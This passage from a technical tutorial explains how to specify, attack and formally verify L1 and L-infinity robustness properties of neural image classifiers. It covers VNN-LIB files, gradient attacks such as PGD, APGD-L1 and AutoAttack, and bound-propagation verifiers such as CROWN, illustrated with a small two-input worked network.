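- *L-infinity property*: m > 0 whenever x1 and x2 are both between 0.7 and 1.3 (radius 0.3).
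- *L1 property*: m > 0 whenever |x1 - 1| + |x2 - 1| ≤ 0.6 (radius 0.6).

The corners of the L-infinity box, such as (1.3, 0.7), are at an L1 distance of 0.6 from (1, 1), so the L1 ball of radius 0.6 is the smallest one around that point that contains the whole box. Proving the L1 property would therefore also prove the L-infinity property. But the L1 property is false, because the ball contains the earlier counterexample (1, 0.4). That point is outside the box, so it does not show whether the L-infinity property holds.

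### The network file and the property file

Verifiers usually take two files. One contains the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format for moving trained networks between programs. An ONNX file stores a graph of standard operations and their constants. The worked network needs three operations:

| Operation | Constants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MatMul (matrix multiplication) | rows (1, 1) and (1, -1) | (x1 + x2, x1 - x2) |
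| Add | (-1, 0) | (x1 + x2 - 1, x1 - x2) |
| Relu | none | (score of A, score of B) |

The other file contains the property in VNN-LIB, the language that the annual verification competition uses. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced its second version in December 2025. After a line that gives the version number, the L-infinity property looks like this:

```
(declare-network worked
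  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.7))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.3))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.7))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.3))

(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
```

The declaration gives the network's inputs and outputs a name, a number type and a shape, here one row of two values. Indices start at zero, so X[0,0] is x1 and X[0,1] is x2, while Y[0,0] is the score of A and Y[0,1] is the score of B. The property file doesn't name an ONNX file, so the user supplies both to the verifier, and the declared shapes have to match the network's. The bounds apply to the ONNX network's input, so they are in normalised units unless the network includes the normalisation step.

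The last line negates the required condition by stating that A scores no higher than B. Together, the five assertions describe a counterexample. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines such a file as satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. "Satisfiable" therefore means that a counterexample exists, and "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds.

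This convention is easy to get backwards, particularly because Demarchi and colleagues, who introduced the first version, describe the output condition as the safe region. If an engineer wrote the last line as A > B, the reference input (1, 1) would satisfy the conditions in the file, and the verifier would return a correctly classified point as a "counterexample".

With more than two classes, the final assertion has to join several comparisons with "or", because the network misclassifies the input if any wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. A file for a classifier of the ten digits needs nine comparisons.

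The type "real" also allows the verifier to ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues added it because many existing verifiers already did so. Anyone who writes a property with this type accepts that rounding could make a proof wrong for the network as it runs on a computer. Types such as float32 (32-bit floating-point numbers) instead require an answer for the arithmetic that the computer uses.

### Writing the L1 property

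The competition's files have mostly described boxes, which favours L-infinity because its perturbation set is a single box. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the specifications could cover properties ranging from robustness "over multiple hyper-boxes" (boxes with any number of dimensions) to safety constraints. NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* likewise documents a function that reads a VNN-LIB file into a list of lower limits, a list of upper limits and some linear conditions on the outputs, with no place for an L1 limit.

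The language itself is more general. Version 2.0 lets authors add, subtract and multiply input and output values, compare the results, and combine comparisons with "and" and "or". It has no absolute value, but with two inputs the four signed inequalities are enough. For the L1 property, these lines replace the four input bounds:

```
(assert (<= (+ X[0,0] X[0,1]) 2.6))
(assert (>= (+ X[0,0] X[0,1]) 1.4))
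(assert (<= (- X[0,0] X[0,1]) 0.6))
(assert (>= (- X[0,0] X[0,1]) -0.6))
```

The counterexample (1, 0.4) satisfies all four, since its sum is 1.4 and its difference is 0.6. It also satisfies the output assertion, so the file is satisfiable.

A digit image needs the short encoding, which uses one helper variable per pixel. VNN-LIB 2.0 has no way to declare a free variable, because every variable must be an input, an output or an internal value of some network.

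The new version offers a way round this, because a file can declare several networks. An engineer could add a trivial network that copies its 784 inputs to its outputs, and use those inputs as the helper variables. The grammar allows this, and the network under test stays unchanged. Another option is to add an output to the tested network that computes the L1 distance from the reference image, and require that output to be at most ε, but then the verifier checks a modified file, not the one that will be deployed. Roy and colleagues make the same criticism of the older practice of merging several networks into one before verification.

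Sources disagree on whether version 1.0 could express an L1 limit. Roy and colleagues state that both versions have the same arithmetic, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) places the language within linear real arithmetic, which includes sums. Ladner and colleagues, however, list linear arithmetic constraints among those that version 1.0 could not express. The disagreement probably reflects the lack of a formal grammar. Each tool's parser accepted slightly different files, so an L1 file that worked with one verifier might have failed with another.

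Version 2.0 fixes the grammar but doesn't require every verifier to support all of it. It defines named subsets of the language and a standard command for reporting what a verifier supports. The VNN-LIB project collects these reports in a database that users can search by type of arithmetic. Marabou 2.0 is one candidate for L1 work, since Wu and colleagues (2024) describe it as checking whether a set of linear and non-linear constraints is satisfiable. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came with a version 2.0 file. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of these files and fell back on the version 1.0 file when they didn't recognise a construct.

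## Searching for a counterexample

An attack searches the perturbation set for an input that makes the margin zero or negative. Most attacks use the gradient, which lists how fast the margin rises as each input rises. A program computes the whole gradient by running the network forward and then working backward through its layers, which takes only a few times as much computation as the output alone.

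### One step along the gradient

Let g be the gradient of the margin m at the reference input c. For a small perturbation δ, the margin is approximately m(c) + g·δ, so the best small step minimizes g·δ. The earlier calculation of a linear function's lowest value over a ball gives that step.

In an L-infinity ball, every input moves by the full ε against the sign of its slope:

δ_i = -ε sign(g_i), for i = 1, ..., d.

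In an L1 ball, the inputs share one budget, and all of it goes to the input j with the largest absolute slope:

δ_j = -ε sign(g_j), and δ_i = 0 for every other input.

If the gradient is (3, -1, 2) and ε is 0.1, the L-infinity step is (-0.1, 0.1, -0.1) and lowers the estimated margin by 0.6. The L1 step is (-0.1, 0, 0) and lowers it by 0.3.

Attack programs usually raise a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, instead of lowering the margin. This reverses the sign of the step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, takes a single step,

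x = c + ε sign(∇L(c)),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The program then clips the result to the valid range.

A single step works well only if the slopes stay roughly the same along the way. In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) tried to alter correctly classified images so that the network would assign them to randomly chosen wrong classes. The one-step L-infinity attack succeeded for 42.5% of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for 3% from ImageNet, a collection of photographs, even with many radii tried for each image. An attack that took ten smaller steps succeeded every time on both datasets.

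### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a small step and a correction. For an L-infinity ball and values between 0 and 1, each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point x.
2. Move to u = x + η sign(∇L(x)), where η is the step size.
3. Project u onto the perturbation set, which means replacing it with the nearest point of the set: x_i = min(max(u_i, 0, c_i - ε), 1, c_i + ε).

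The set is a box, so the program can project onto it by clipping each value separately. With a reference value of 0.5 and a radius of 0.03, it clips a step to 0.535 back to 0.53.

Kurakin and colleagues had already repeated the sign step in their basic iterative method. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), PGD is essentially the same procedure, restarted from many points in the ball. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that the loss levelled off after a few iterations and that the final losses from 100,000 random starts were close together. It concluded that PGD is about as strong as a gradient-based attack can be. This was too optimistic, because later attacks have found counterexamples that PGD missed.

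### Both attacks on the worked network

At (1, 1), the example network's margin is 1. The first ReLU receives 1 and has a slope of 1. The second receives exactly 0, where a ReLU has no single slope. Software usually sets the slope there to 0, which makes the gradient of the margin (1, 1).

For the L-infinity property with radius 0.3, the sign step lowers both inputs by 0.3 and reaches (0.7, 0.7), where m = 0.4. The gradient there is still (1, 1), so the next step lowers both inputs again and the projection returns them to (0.7, 0.7). The attack finds no counterexample, which leaves the property undecided.

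For the L1 property, with its radius of 0.6, the two slopes are equal, so the attack may use its whole step on either input. Lowering x1 leads to (0.4, 1), where m = 0.4 and no nearby allowed point has a lower m, so a program that always breaks ties in favour of x1 gets stuck there. Lowering x2 leads to the earlier counterexample (1, 0.4), where m = -0.2. The gradient at (1, 1) doesn't show this difference because it leaves out the second ReLU, which turns on only when x2 falls below x1.

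The attack succeeds from a different starting point in the ball, such as (1.1, 0.9). There the second ReLU's input is 0.2, so it is on. The gradient is (1, 1) - (1, -1) = (0, 2), so the step changes only x2. Lowering x2 by 0.6 gives (1.1, 0.3), and the nearest point of the ball is the counterexample (1, 0.4). With steps of 0.6, the attack reaches this counterexample within two steps from any start where x1 is greater than x2, which is half the ball. The chance that ten random starts all fail is therefore 1 in 1,024.

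Testers restart attacks from random points. But for a network with thousands of inputs, nobody knows what share of starting points leads to a counterexample, so testers can't use failed restarts to calculate the probability that no counterexample exists.

### Why L1 attacks are harder to run

The tie is specific to this example, but the single-coordinate step is a problem in any large network. In 100 steps, an attack that changes one value per step can alter at most 100 of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour image. Researchers have tried several ways to overcome this limit.

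EAD, the attack that Chen and colleagues introduced, treats the size of the perturbation as a cost. When any wrong answer will do, it minimises

c · max(m(x), -κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

over valid images, where δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖₁ and ‖δ‖₂ are its L1 and L2 sizes. Here c is a weight, not the reference input. It sets how much the margin counts, β sets how much the L1 size counts, and κ is how far below zero the attack should push the margin.

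The L1 term has a kink at zero, and ordinary gradient steps rarely set a change to exactly zero. EAD therefore takes a gradient step on the other two terms and then shrinks every change by β, setting any change of β or less to zero. With β = 0.001, a change of 0.05 becomes 0.049 and a change of 0.0005 becomes zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, EAD's successful perturbations had an average L1 size of 6.07, compared with 17.53 for a repeated L1 gradient step. The largest change to any one value was higher with EAD, at 0.17 compared with 0.055. EAD is slow because by default it tries nine values of c with 1,000 iterations each. It also has no fixed radius, so a tester has to discard any perturbation that is too large.

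*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) introduced SLIDE, an L1 attack designed to be fast enough to use during training. At each step, SLIDE picks the input values with the steepest slopes, down to a chosen percentile, moves them all by equal amounts, and projects the result onto the L1 ball. It skips any value already at the edge of the valid range that the step would push further out. SLIDE was competitive with EAD, which takes more computation.

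The number of inputs to change at once still has to be guessed. In their work on L1 attacks, Croce and Hein found that changing 1% of the values, about 31 in a CIFAR-10 image, worked best on average for SLIDE, but the best share varied between networks. Their own attack, APGD-L1, adjusts the share as it runs, so that early steps explore widely and later ones make small corrections. It starts by changing a fifth of the values. At regular checkpoints, it counts how many values the best perturbation so far has changed and divides that count by 1.5 to get the number to change next.

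APGD-L1 projects each candidate exactly onto the part of the L1 ball that lies within the valid range of 0 to 1. It reduces the size of every proposed change by the same amount λ, caps each change at the room left before 0 or 1, and chooses λ so that the sizes add up to the radius. If the capped changes already fit within the radius, λ is zero. For example, with original values of (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), a radius of 0.5 and a candidate of (1.5, 1.0, 0.8), the proposed changes are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, but the first value can rise by only 0.1. With λ = 0.2, the changes become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5, and the projected point is (1.0, 0.8, 0.6).

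Points with a high loss tend to lie on the edges and corners of the L1 set, and a search from inside the set is slow to find them. APGD-L1 therefore spends 30% of its iterations in a ball of three times the allowed radius, 30% in one of twice the radius, and the rest in the ball of the allowed radius. With 100 iterations, it reduced robust accuracy more than every competing attack on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 networks.

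L1 attacks do not always concentrate their perturbations in a few values. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) cites earlier work in which a group of attacks including APGD-L1 found widely spread perturbations that SLIDE had missed. The spread depends on the algorithm as well as the norm. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), APGD-L1 produced more concentrated perturbations than a rival attack by one measure, but for most networks it changed more values. A tester who wants to know what a few corrupted pixels can do should therefore count the changed values as well as measure the total change.

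### How a weak attack misleads

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is poor, and the measured accuracy is the same in both cases. A common cause of poor attacks is gradient masking, where counterexamples exist but the gradient doesn't point towards them. The worked network was a small example of this, since its second ReLU had a slope of zero at the starting point.

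Tramèr and Boneh found gradient masking in a network they had trained on handwritten digits against L-infinity attacks of radius ε = 0.3. Its first layer had learned functions of the form ReLU(α(x - ε)), which output zero for any pixel value up to ε. Most pixels in these images are 0, and an L-infinity attack can't raise them past that threshold. An L1 attack can, but the slope is zero up to the threshold, so an attack that follows gradients can't detect that raising the pixel would help. The network therefore appeared robust to gradient-based L1 attacks, but attacks that didn't use gradients broke it.

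Rounding can also hide the gradient when scores are large. Many attacks use the cross-entropy loss, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. The slope of each wrong class's score contributes to the gradient in proportion to that class's probability, and the slope of the correct class's score contributes in proportion to how far its probability falls short of 1. If the correct class's score is 200 higher than any other, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to 1 and the others to 0. The computed gradient is then zero, so the attack does not change the input.

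*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose computed gradient was zero at almost every input value, which made PGD ineffective against it. Dividing all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change which one is highest, but it let the same attack find many more counterexamples.

Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It is minus the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, the DLR is -(5 - 3)/(5 - 1) = -0.5, and it is the same for 500, 300 and 100. In their tests, attacks using the plain negative margin, another common loss, left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using DLR, and never more than 5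 points lower. DLR needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on the network in the worked example.

Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off early, so more iterations don't necessarily fix a weak attack. Their replacement, APGD, starts with a step of twice the radius. It halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. APGD beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of 43 networks with the cross-entropy loss, and on 35 with the DLR loss.

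PGD can also miss a counterexample when the loss is smooth. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) examines four images on which PGD failed after 20 restarts of 200 steps, while an attack aimed at particular wrong classes succeeded. The loss around these images was fairly smooth, but over much of the ball its slope led PGD away from the counterexample.

A few quick checks expose many of these failures. A working attack should bring accuracy to zero when the radius is large enough to turn any image into any other. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that one repeated gradient attack with the cross-entropy loss left 16% accuracy at that radius, which suggested masking. Accuracy should also fall as the radius or the number of steps grows, and papers on new defences often include curves that show this. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification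 and Attenuation* (2026) varies PGD from 1 to 200 steps and the radius from 2/255 to 64/255. Another warning sign is an attack without gradients that outperforms one with them. These checks can show that an attack is broken, but a network can pass all of them and still have counterexamples that nobody has found.

### AutoAttack

When every research group chooses its own attack settings, some will choose weak ones, by accident or otherwise. In 2020 Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

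- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a version of DLR that aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, instead of the worst one within a radius.
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients and may run the network 5,000 times per image.

The first three attacks in AutoAttack run for 100 iterations at a time. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, it reduced robust accuracy below the figure in the original paper, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

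An L1 version of AutoAttack followed in 2021. It uses APGD-L1 with five random starts for each loss, the L1 form of FAB and an adapted Square Attack. Croce and Hein compared it on 12 CIFAR-10 networks at radius 12 with the combined result of five other L1 attacks, which were allowed more than twice as much computation. It matched or beat them on eight networks and fell short by at most 0.7 points on the other four.

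AutoAttack remains the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks defences. Robust accuracy can be much lower under AutoAttack than under an ordinary PGD test. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% for a training method under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at radius 8/255.

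A paper that lists AutoAttack in its results table may not have used the full test, however. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images, and acknowledges that it therefore misses some borderline images. Even the full version has fixed settings, so it can't adapt to an unusual defence. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. A checklist by Carlini and colleagues, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), also includes attacks designed against the particular defence.

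### Comparing the attacks themselves

Papers that introduce an attack usually present evidence that it beats older ones, but their comparisons often give the attacks different amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and recorded the smallest successful perturbation that each attack found.

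From these sizes they drew a curve of robust accuracy against radius. A better attack makes the curve fall sooner and leaves less area under it. As a benchmark they used the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks had found for each image. If A is the area for one attack, A* the area for this combined best attack, ρ the accuracy on unperturbed images and ε₀ the radius at which the combined attack reaches zero accuracy, the score is

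(ρε₀ - A) / (ρε₀ - A*).

An attack scores 1 if it always matches the best attack and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. For example, with ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 10 and A* = 3, an attack with an area of 4.5 has a score of (9 - 4.5)/(9 - 3) = 0.75. The table gives average scores for four L1 attacks, as percentages.

| L1 attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PDPGD | 93.2 | 97.3 |
| APGD-L1 | 90.9 | 98.0 |
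| APGD aimed at specific classes | 85.4 | 94.8 |
| EAD | 70.0 | 90.7 |

PDPGD, a gradient attack that also minimises the size of the perturbation, took about a third as long as APGD-L1 on ImageNet for nearly the same score. No attack scored 100% on its own, which supports running several. The scores compare each attack with the best perturbations any of these attacks found, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean an attack had found the smallest possible perturbations.

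The software mattered as much as the algorithm. For L1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, but the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART started the attack from five random points at each radius instead of one, which used up the limit before it had tried smaller radii. Restarts help only if the limit is high enough to allow for them. In the ImageNet tests for L-infinity, the original APGD code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss and the other used DLR, but Cinà and colleagues did not isolate the loss as the cause.

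A follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), again places PDPGD and APGD among the few consistently strong attacks and advises testers to check an attack's code before relying on it.

### Searching without gradients

A black-box attack runs the network without looking inside it. Some of these attacks use the network's scores, and others use only its final answer. Square Attack, which uses the scores, makes a random change to a square patch of the image, keeps the change if the loss rises, and repeats. Croce and Hein's L1 version makes each candidate change three times larger and then projects the image back onto the permitted set, which concentrates the change in fewer values.

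This kind of search never computes a gradient, so masked gradients do not affect it. On one network with heavily masked gradients, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.2% at L1 radius 12, while the gradient attack ALMA reduced it only to 74.5%. APGD-L1 did better than Square Attack on the other 11 networks in that comparison, as one would expect when the gradient carries useful information.

Verifiers also use attacks. If a property is false, no proof exists, and time spent computing bounds is wasted unless it leads to a counterexample. A short attack may find one immediately, as restarted PGD does for the worked network's L1 property. The annual competition gives a correct counterexample the same score as a correct proof. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, NNV first ran the network on a fixed number of sample inputs. If none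 of them violated the property, it computed a rough enclosure of the possible outputs, then a tighter one, and finally, where possible, the exact set.

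## Computing guaranteed bounds on the output

A verifier that computes bounds handles the whole perturbation set at once, whereas an attack runs the network on one input at a time. The verifier computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each unit can take over that set. The final range, for the margin, may be wider than the true one, but a positive lower end still proves the property.

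### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method gives every value in the network a lower and an upper limit. To find the lower limit of a weighted sum, the program uses the lower limit of each value with a positive weight and the upper limit of each value with a negative weight. To find the upper limit, it does the reverse. A ReLU turns any negative limit into zero. Computing these limits takes about as much work as running the network twice.

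For the worked network's L-infinity property, x1 and x2 both lie between 0.7 and 1.3, and the calculation goes as follows.

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 - 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| x1 - x2 | -0.6 | 0.6 |
| ReLU(x1 - x2) | 0 | 0.6 |
| m | 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2 | 1.6 - 0 = 1.6 |

The lower limit is negative, so the property stays undecided. In fact the smallest margin is 0.4. If x1 is at most x2, the second ReLU is zero and the margin is x1 + x2 - 1, which is at least 0.4. Otherwise the margin is 2x2 - 1, which is also at least 0.4.

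The interval bound is too low because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. The first ReLU is lowest at (0.7, 0.7) and the second is highest at (1.3, 0.7). Wang, Pei and colleagues call this the dependency problem in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. Their minimal example is 2x - x, which lies between 0 and 1 when x does, but interval arithmetic returns a range from -1 to 2.

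Rounding error could invalidate the guarantee, since a computed lower limit might be slightly above the exact one. In Neurify, Wang and colleagues therefore round every lower limit down and every upper limit up after each operation.

### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

A ReLU whose input can't change sign within the perturbation set behaves like a straight line there, so it causes no error if the verifier treats it as one. The trouble comes from unstable ReLUs. Suppose such a ReLU has an input y between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its output z satisfies three linear inequalities:

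z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, and z ≤ u(y - l)/(u - l).

On a graph of z against y, these enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU runs along the two lower sides. No smaller convex set contains it, so the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU that depends only on the range of its input.

In the worked network, x1 + x2 - 1 is always positive, so its ReLU is stable. The other ReLU is unstable, with l = -0.6 and u = 0.6, so its output z is at least 0, at least x1 - x2 and at most 0.5(x1 - x2) + 0.3. A linear solver can minimise x1 + x2 - 1 - z under these constraints and the limits on x1 and x2. The minimum is 0.1, which proves the property.

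*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) added a linear approximation of the whole network to a solver's problem, using this triangle. Wang and colleagues criticised it for computing l and u with plain interval arithmetic, which can make the range too wide and the triangle too large. Solvers are also slow on big networks. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note that linear programs are hard to run in parallel on graphics processors, and that methods without a solver can be several orders of magnitude faster.

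### Symbolic linear bounds

A verifier can avoid much of the dependency problem by storing an expression for each unit instead of just a lower and an upper bound. ReluVal, a tool built by Wang and colleagues, writes these expressions in terms of the network's inputs. Their example is a tiny steering network that takes the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Interval arithmetic puts the output between 0 and 22. Because both units are always positive, ReluVal can subtract the expressions to get x + 2y, which is between 6 and 16. The property requires the output, a steering angle, to be below 20, so only the second range proves it.

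At an unstable ReLU, however, ReluVal discards the expression and keeps only the range from 0 to u. On the worked network this gives m ≥ x1 + x2 - 1 - 0.6, with a minimum of -0.2, which is no better than interval arithmetic.

Neurify keeps an expression there as well. It encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines,

u·y/(u - l) ≤ z ≤ u(y - l)/(u - l).

The upper line is the top of the triangle, and the lower line has the same slope. Neither is ever further from the ReLU than -ul/(u - l), which is 0.3 in the worked network, while ReluVal's upper limit of 0.6 can be off by the full 0.6. Since the margin subtracts the second ReLU, a lower bound on the margin needs the upper line:

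m ≥ (x1 + x2 - 1) - (0.5(x1 - x2) + 0.3) = 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 - 1.3.

Both weights are positive, so the minimum over the box is at (0.7, 0.7), where the expression equals 0.35 + 1.05 - 1.3 = 0.1. This proves the property without a solver.

The proof works only because the verifier bounds the margin as one expression. Bounding the two scores separately would give at least 0.4 for A and at most 0.6 for B, so the lower bound on the margin would again be -0.2.

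To measure the gain, Wang and colleagues computed output ranges for 100 MNIST images on three networks, each with two hidden layers, at five L-infinity radii from 1 to 25 grey levels. The table gives the average widths of those ranges.

| Units per hidden layer | Interval arithmetic | Neurify's linear bounds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 111.87 | 52.22 | 53% |
| 50 | 230.27 | 101.72 | 56% |
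| 512 | 1271.19 | 624.27 | 51% |

The reported improvement of at least 100% is the difference in width divided by the smaller width, so the narrower ranges are about half as wide as the others. The averages mix small radii with very large ones, so we can't infer from them how many more properties could be proved with the narrower ranges.

### Working backward from the margin

ReluVal and Neurify carry their expressions forward from the input. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, starts from the output and substitutes backward:

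1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output by a line below it if its weight is positive, or by a line above it if its weight is negative.
3. Replace each ReLU's input by the weighted sum that produces it, and collect the terms that share a unit.
4. Repeat the last two steps until only the network's inputs remain.

The order matters when one unit affects the margin along several paths. Suppose an unstable ReLU feeds two later units that are always positive, the margin is the difference between them, and the ReLU's contributions to it cancel. Backward substitution collects the terms first, so the ReLU drops out before the verifier relaxes it. A forward method has already replaced the ReLU with an upper and a lower line, and subtracting one from the other leaves the gap between them in the bound on the margin.

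The lines require l and u for every unstable ReLU. The verifier gets these by running the same procedure on each hidden unit, one layer at a time, as if that unit were the output. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) notes that the total computation therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. Even so, Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of over 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

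The method works for any activation function, not just ReLU, if the verifier can find a line above it and a line below it. For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, these lines can be tangents and chords.

### Where the norm enters

Backward substitution ends with a linear function of the input, w·x + b, that never exceeds the margin. Only now does the verifier need the norm. It takes the function's value at the reference input c and subtracts the radius times the dual norm of the weights, the formula derived earlier for a linear function over a ball:

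m ≥ w·c + b - ε‖w‖*,

where ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute weights for L-infinity and the largest absolute weight for L1. The verifier uses the same formula to find the range of each hidden unit.

For the example network's L-infinity property, the function is 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 - 1.3. It equals 0.7 at (1, 1), and its minimum when each input changes by at most 0.3 is 0.7 - 0.3 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.1, as before.

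The L1 property has a radius of 0.6. All the weights in the hidden layer have size 1, so each unit's input can move by 0.6 in either direction. That puts x1 + x2 - 1 between 0.4 and 1.6 and x1 - x2 between -0.6 and 0.6, exactly the ranges of the L-infinity property. The linear function is therefore the same too, but its minimum is different:

0.7 - 0.6 × 1.5 = -0.2.

The formula also gives the input that reaches this minimum, (1, 0.4), where x2 is lowered by the full 0.6. This is the earlier counterexample, whose margin is -0.2, so the bound is exact. At this point x1 - x2 is 0.6, where the upper line touches the ReLU. The L-infinity bound was lowest at (0.7, 0.7), where x1 - x2 is 0 and the line is 0.3 above the ReLU. That error accounts for the difference between the bound of 0.1 and the true minimum of 0.4.

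A tool that accepts only boxes would have to let x1 and x2 range separately from 0.4 to 1.6. The ranges of the two hidden units would be twice as wide, and interval arithmetic would give a lower bound of -1.2 instead of -0.2.

Verifiers built on quite different mathematics still need to minimise a linear function over the input set. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), for example, breaks the problem into small subproblems, and this is one of them.

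When inputs must stay between 0 and 1, the dual-norm formula is often too pessimistic for L1. The greedy procedure described earlier, which moves the inputs with the largest absolute weights to their limits first, gives the exact minimum. Croce and Hein derived the same solution for the steepest step of an L1 attack.

Taking the valid range of input values into account can decide whether a proof succeeds. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) calculates distances from an image to the edges of the network's linear regions, and reports that taking the valid range into account raised its guaranteed lower bounds by 20% on average.

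### Choosing and tuning the slopes

The triangle fixes the upper line for an unstable ReLU, but the lower line can be any line αy with α between 0 and 1, since none of these rises above the ReLU. Neurify sets α to the slope of the upper line. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

If l = -0.6 and u = 0.2, for example, Neurify's slope is 0.25 and CROWN's is 0. Neurify's line has a smaller maximum error (0.15, compared with 0.2), but CROWN's has a smaller area between the line and the ReLU (0.02, compared with 0.06) because it equals the ReLU for negative inputs.

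Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that also uses parallel lines. They took 100 images per network, skipped any that the network misclassified, and searched for the largest radius at which they could prove that one randomly chosen wrong class wouldn't outscore the correct one. They searched by trial and error because changing the radius changes the hidden ranges, which changes the lines. The table gives the average radii.

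| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | L1 | 1.58 | 1.88 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | L-infinity | 0.0082 | 0.0100 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | L1 | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | L-infinity | 0.0013 | 0.0017 |

CROWN's radii are 19% to 26% larger and take less than three times as long to compute, but they are still small. If pixel values span a range of 1, an L-infinity radius of 0.0017 is less than half the gap between adjacent pixel values in an ordinary image file, so the original is the only image within that radius that such a file can store.

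A slope that suits one ReLU may be wrong for the network as a whole. Suppose we want an upper bound on the worked network's margin over the L1 ball of radius 0.6, as we would if the margin fed into another layer. Putting αy below the second ReLU gives

m ≤ (x1 + x2 - 1) - α(x1 - x2) = (1 - α)x1 + (1 + α)x2 - 1.

This equals 1 at the centre, and its largest weight is 1 + α, so m ≤ 1 + 0.6(1 + α). Here u equals |l|, so every slope gives the same area and CROWN's rule sets α = 1, which gives a bound of 2.2. With α = 0, the bound is 1.6, the true maximum. Over the L-infinity ball of radius 0.3, every slope gives 1.6. The best slope can therefore depend on the norm as well as on the rest of the network.

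Alpha-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient steps. The program computes how the final bound changes with each α, moves every α slightly to tighten the bound, and repeats. In the example, it would keep lowering α until it reached 0. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any time without losing soundness. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the resulting bounds as competitive with those of linear programming, while the method still runs efficiently on graphics processors. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) extends the idea beyond ReLUs, starting from the same observation that the best lines for each unit separately may not give the tightest final bound.

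### Zonotopes and star sets

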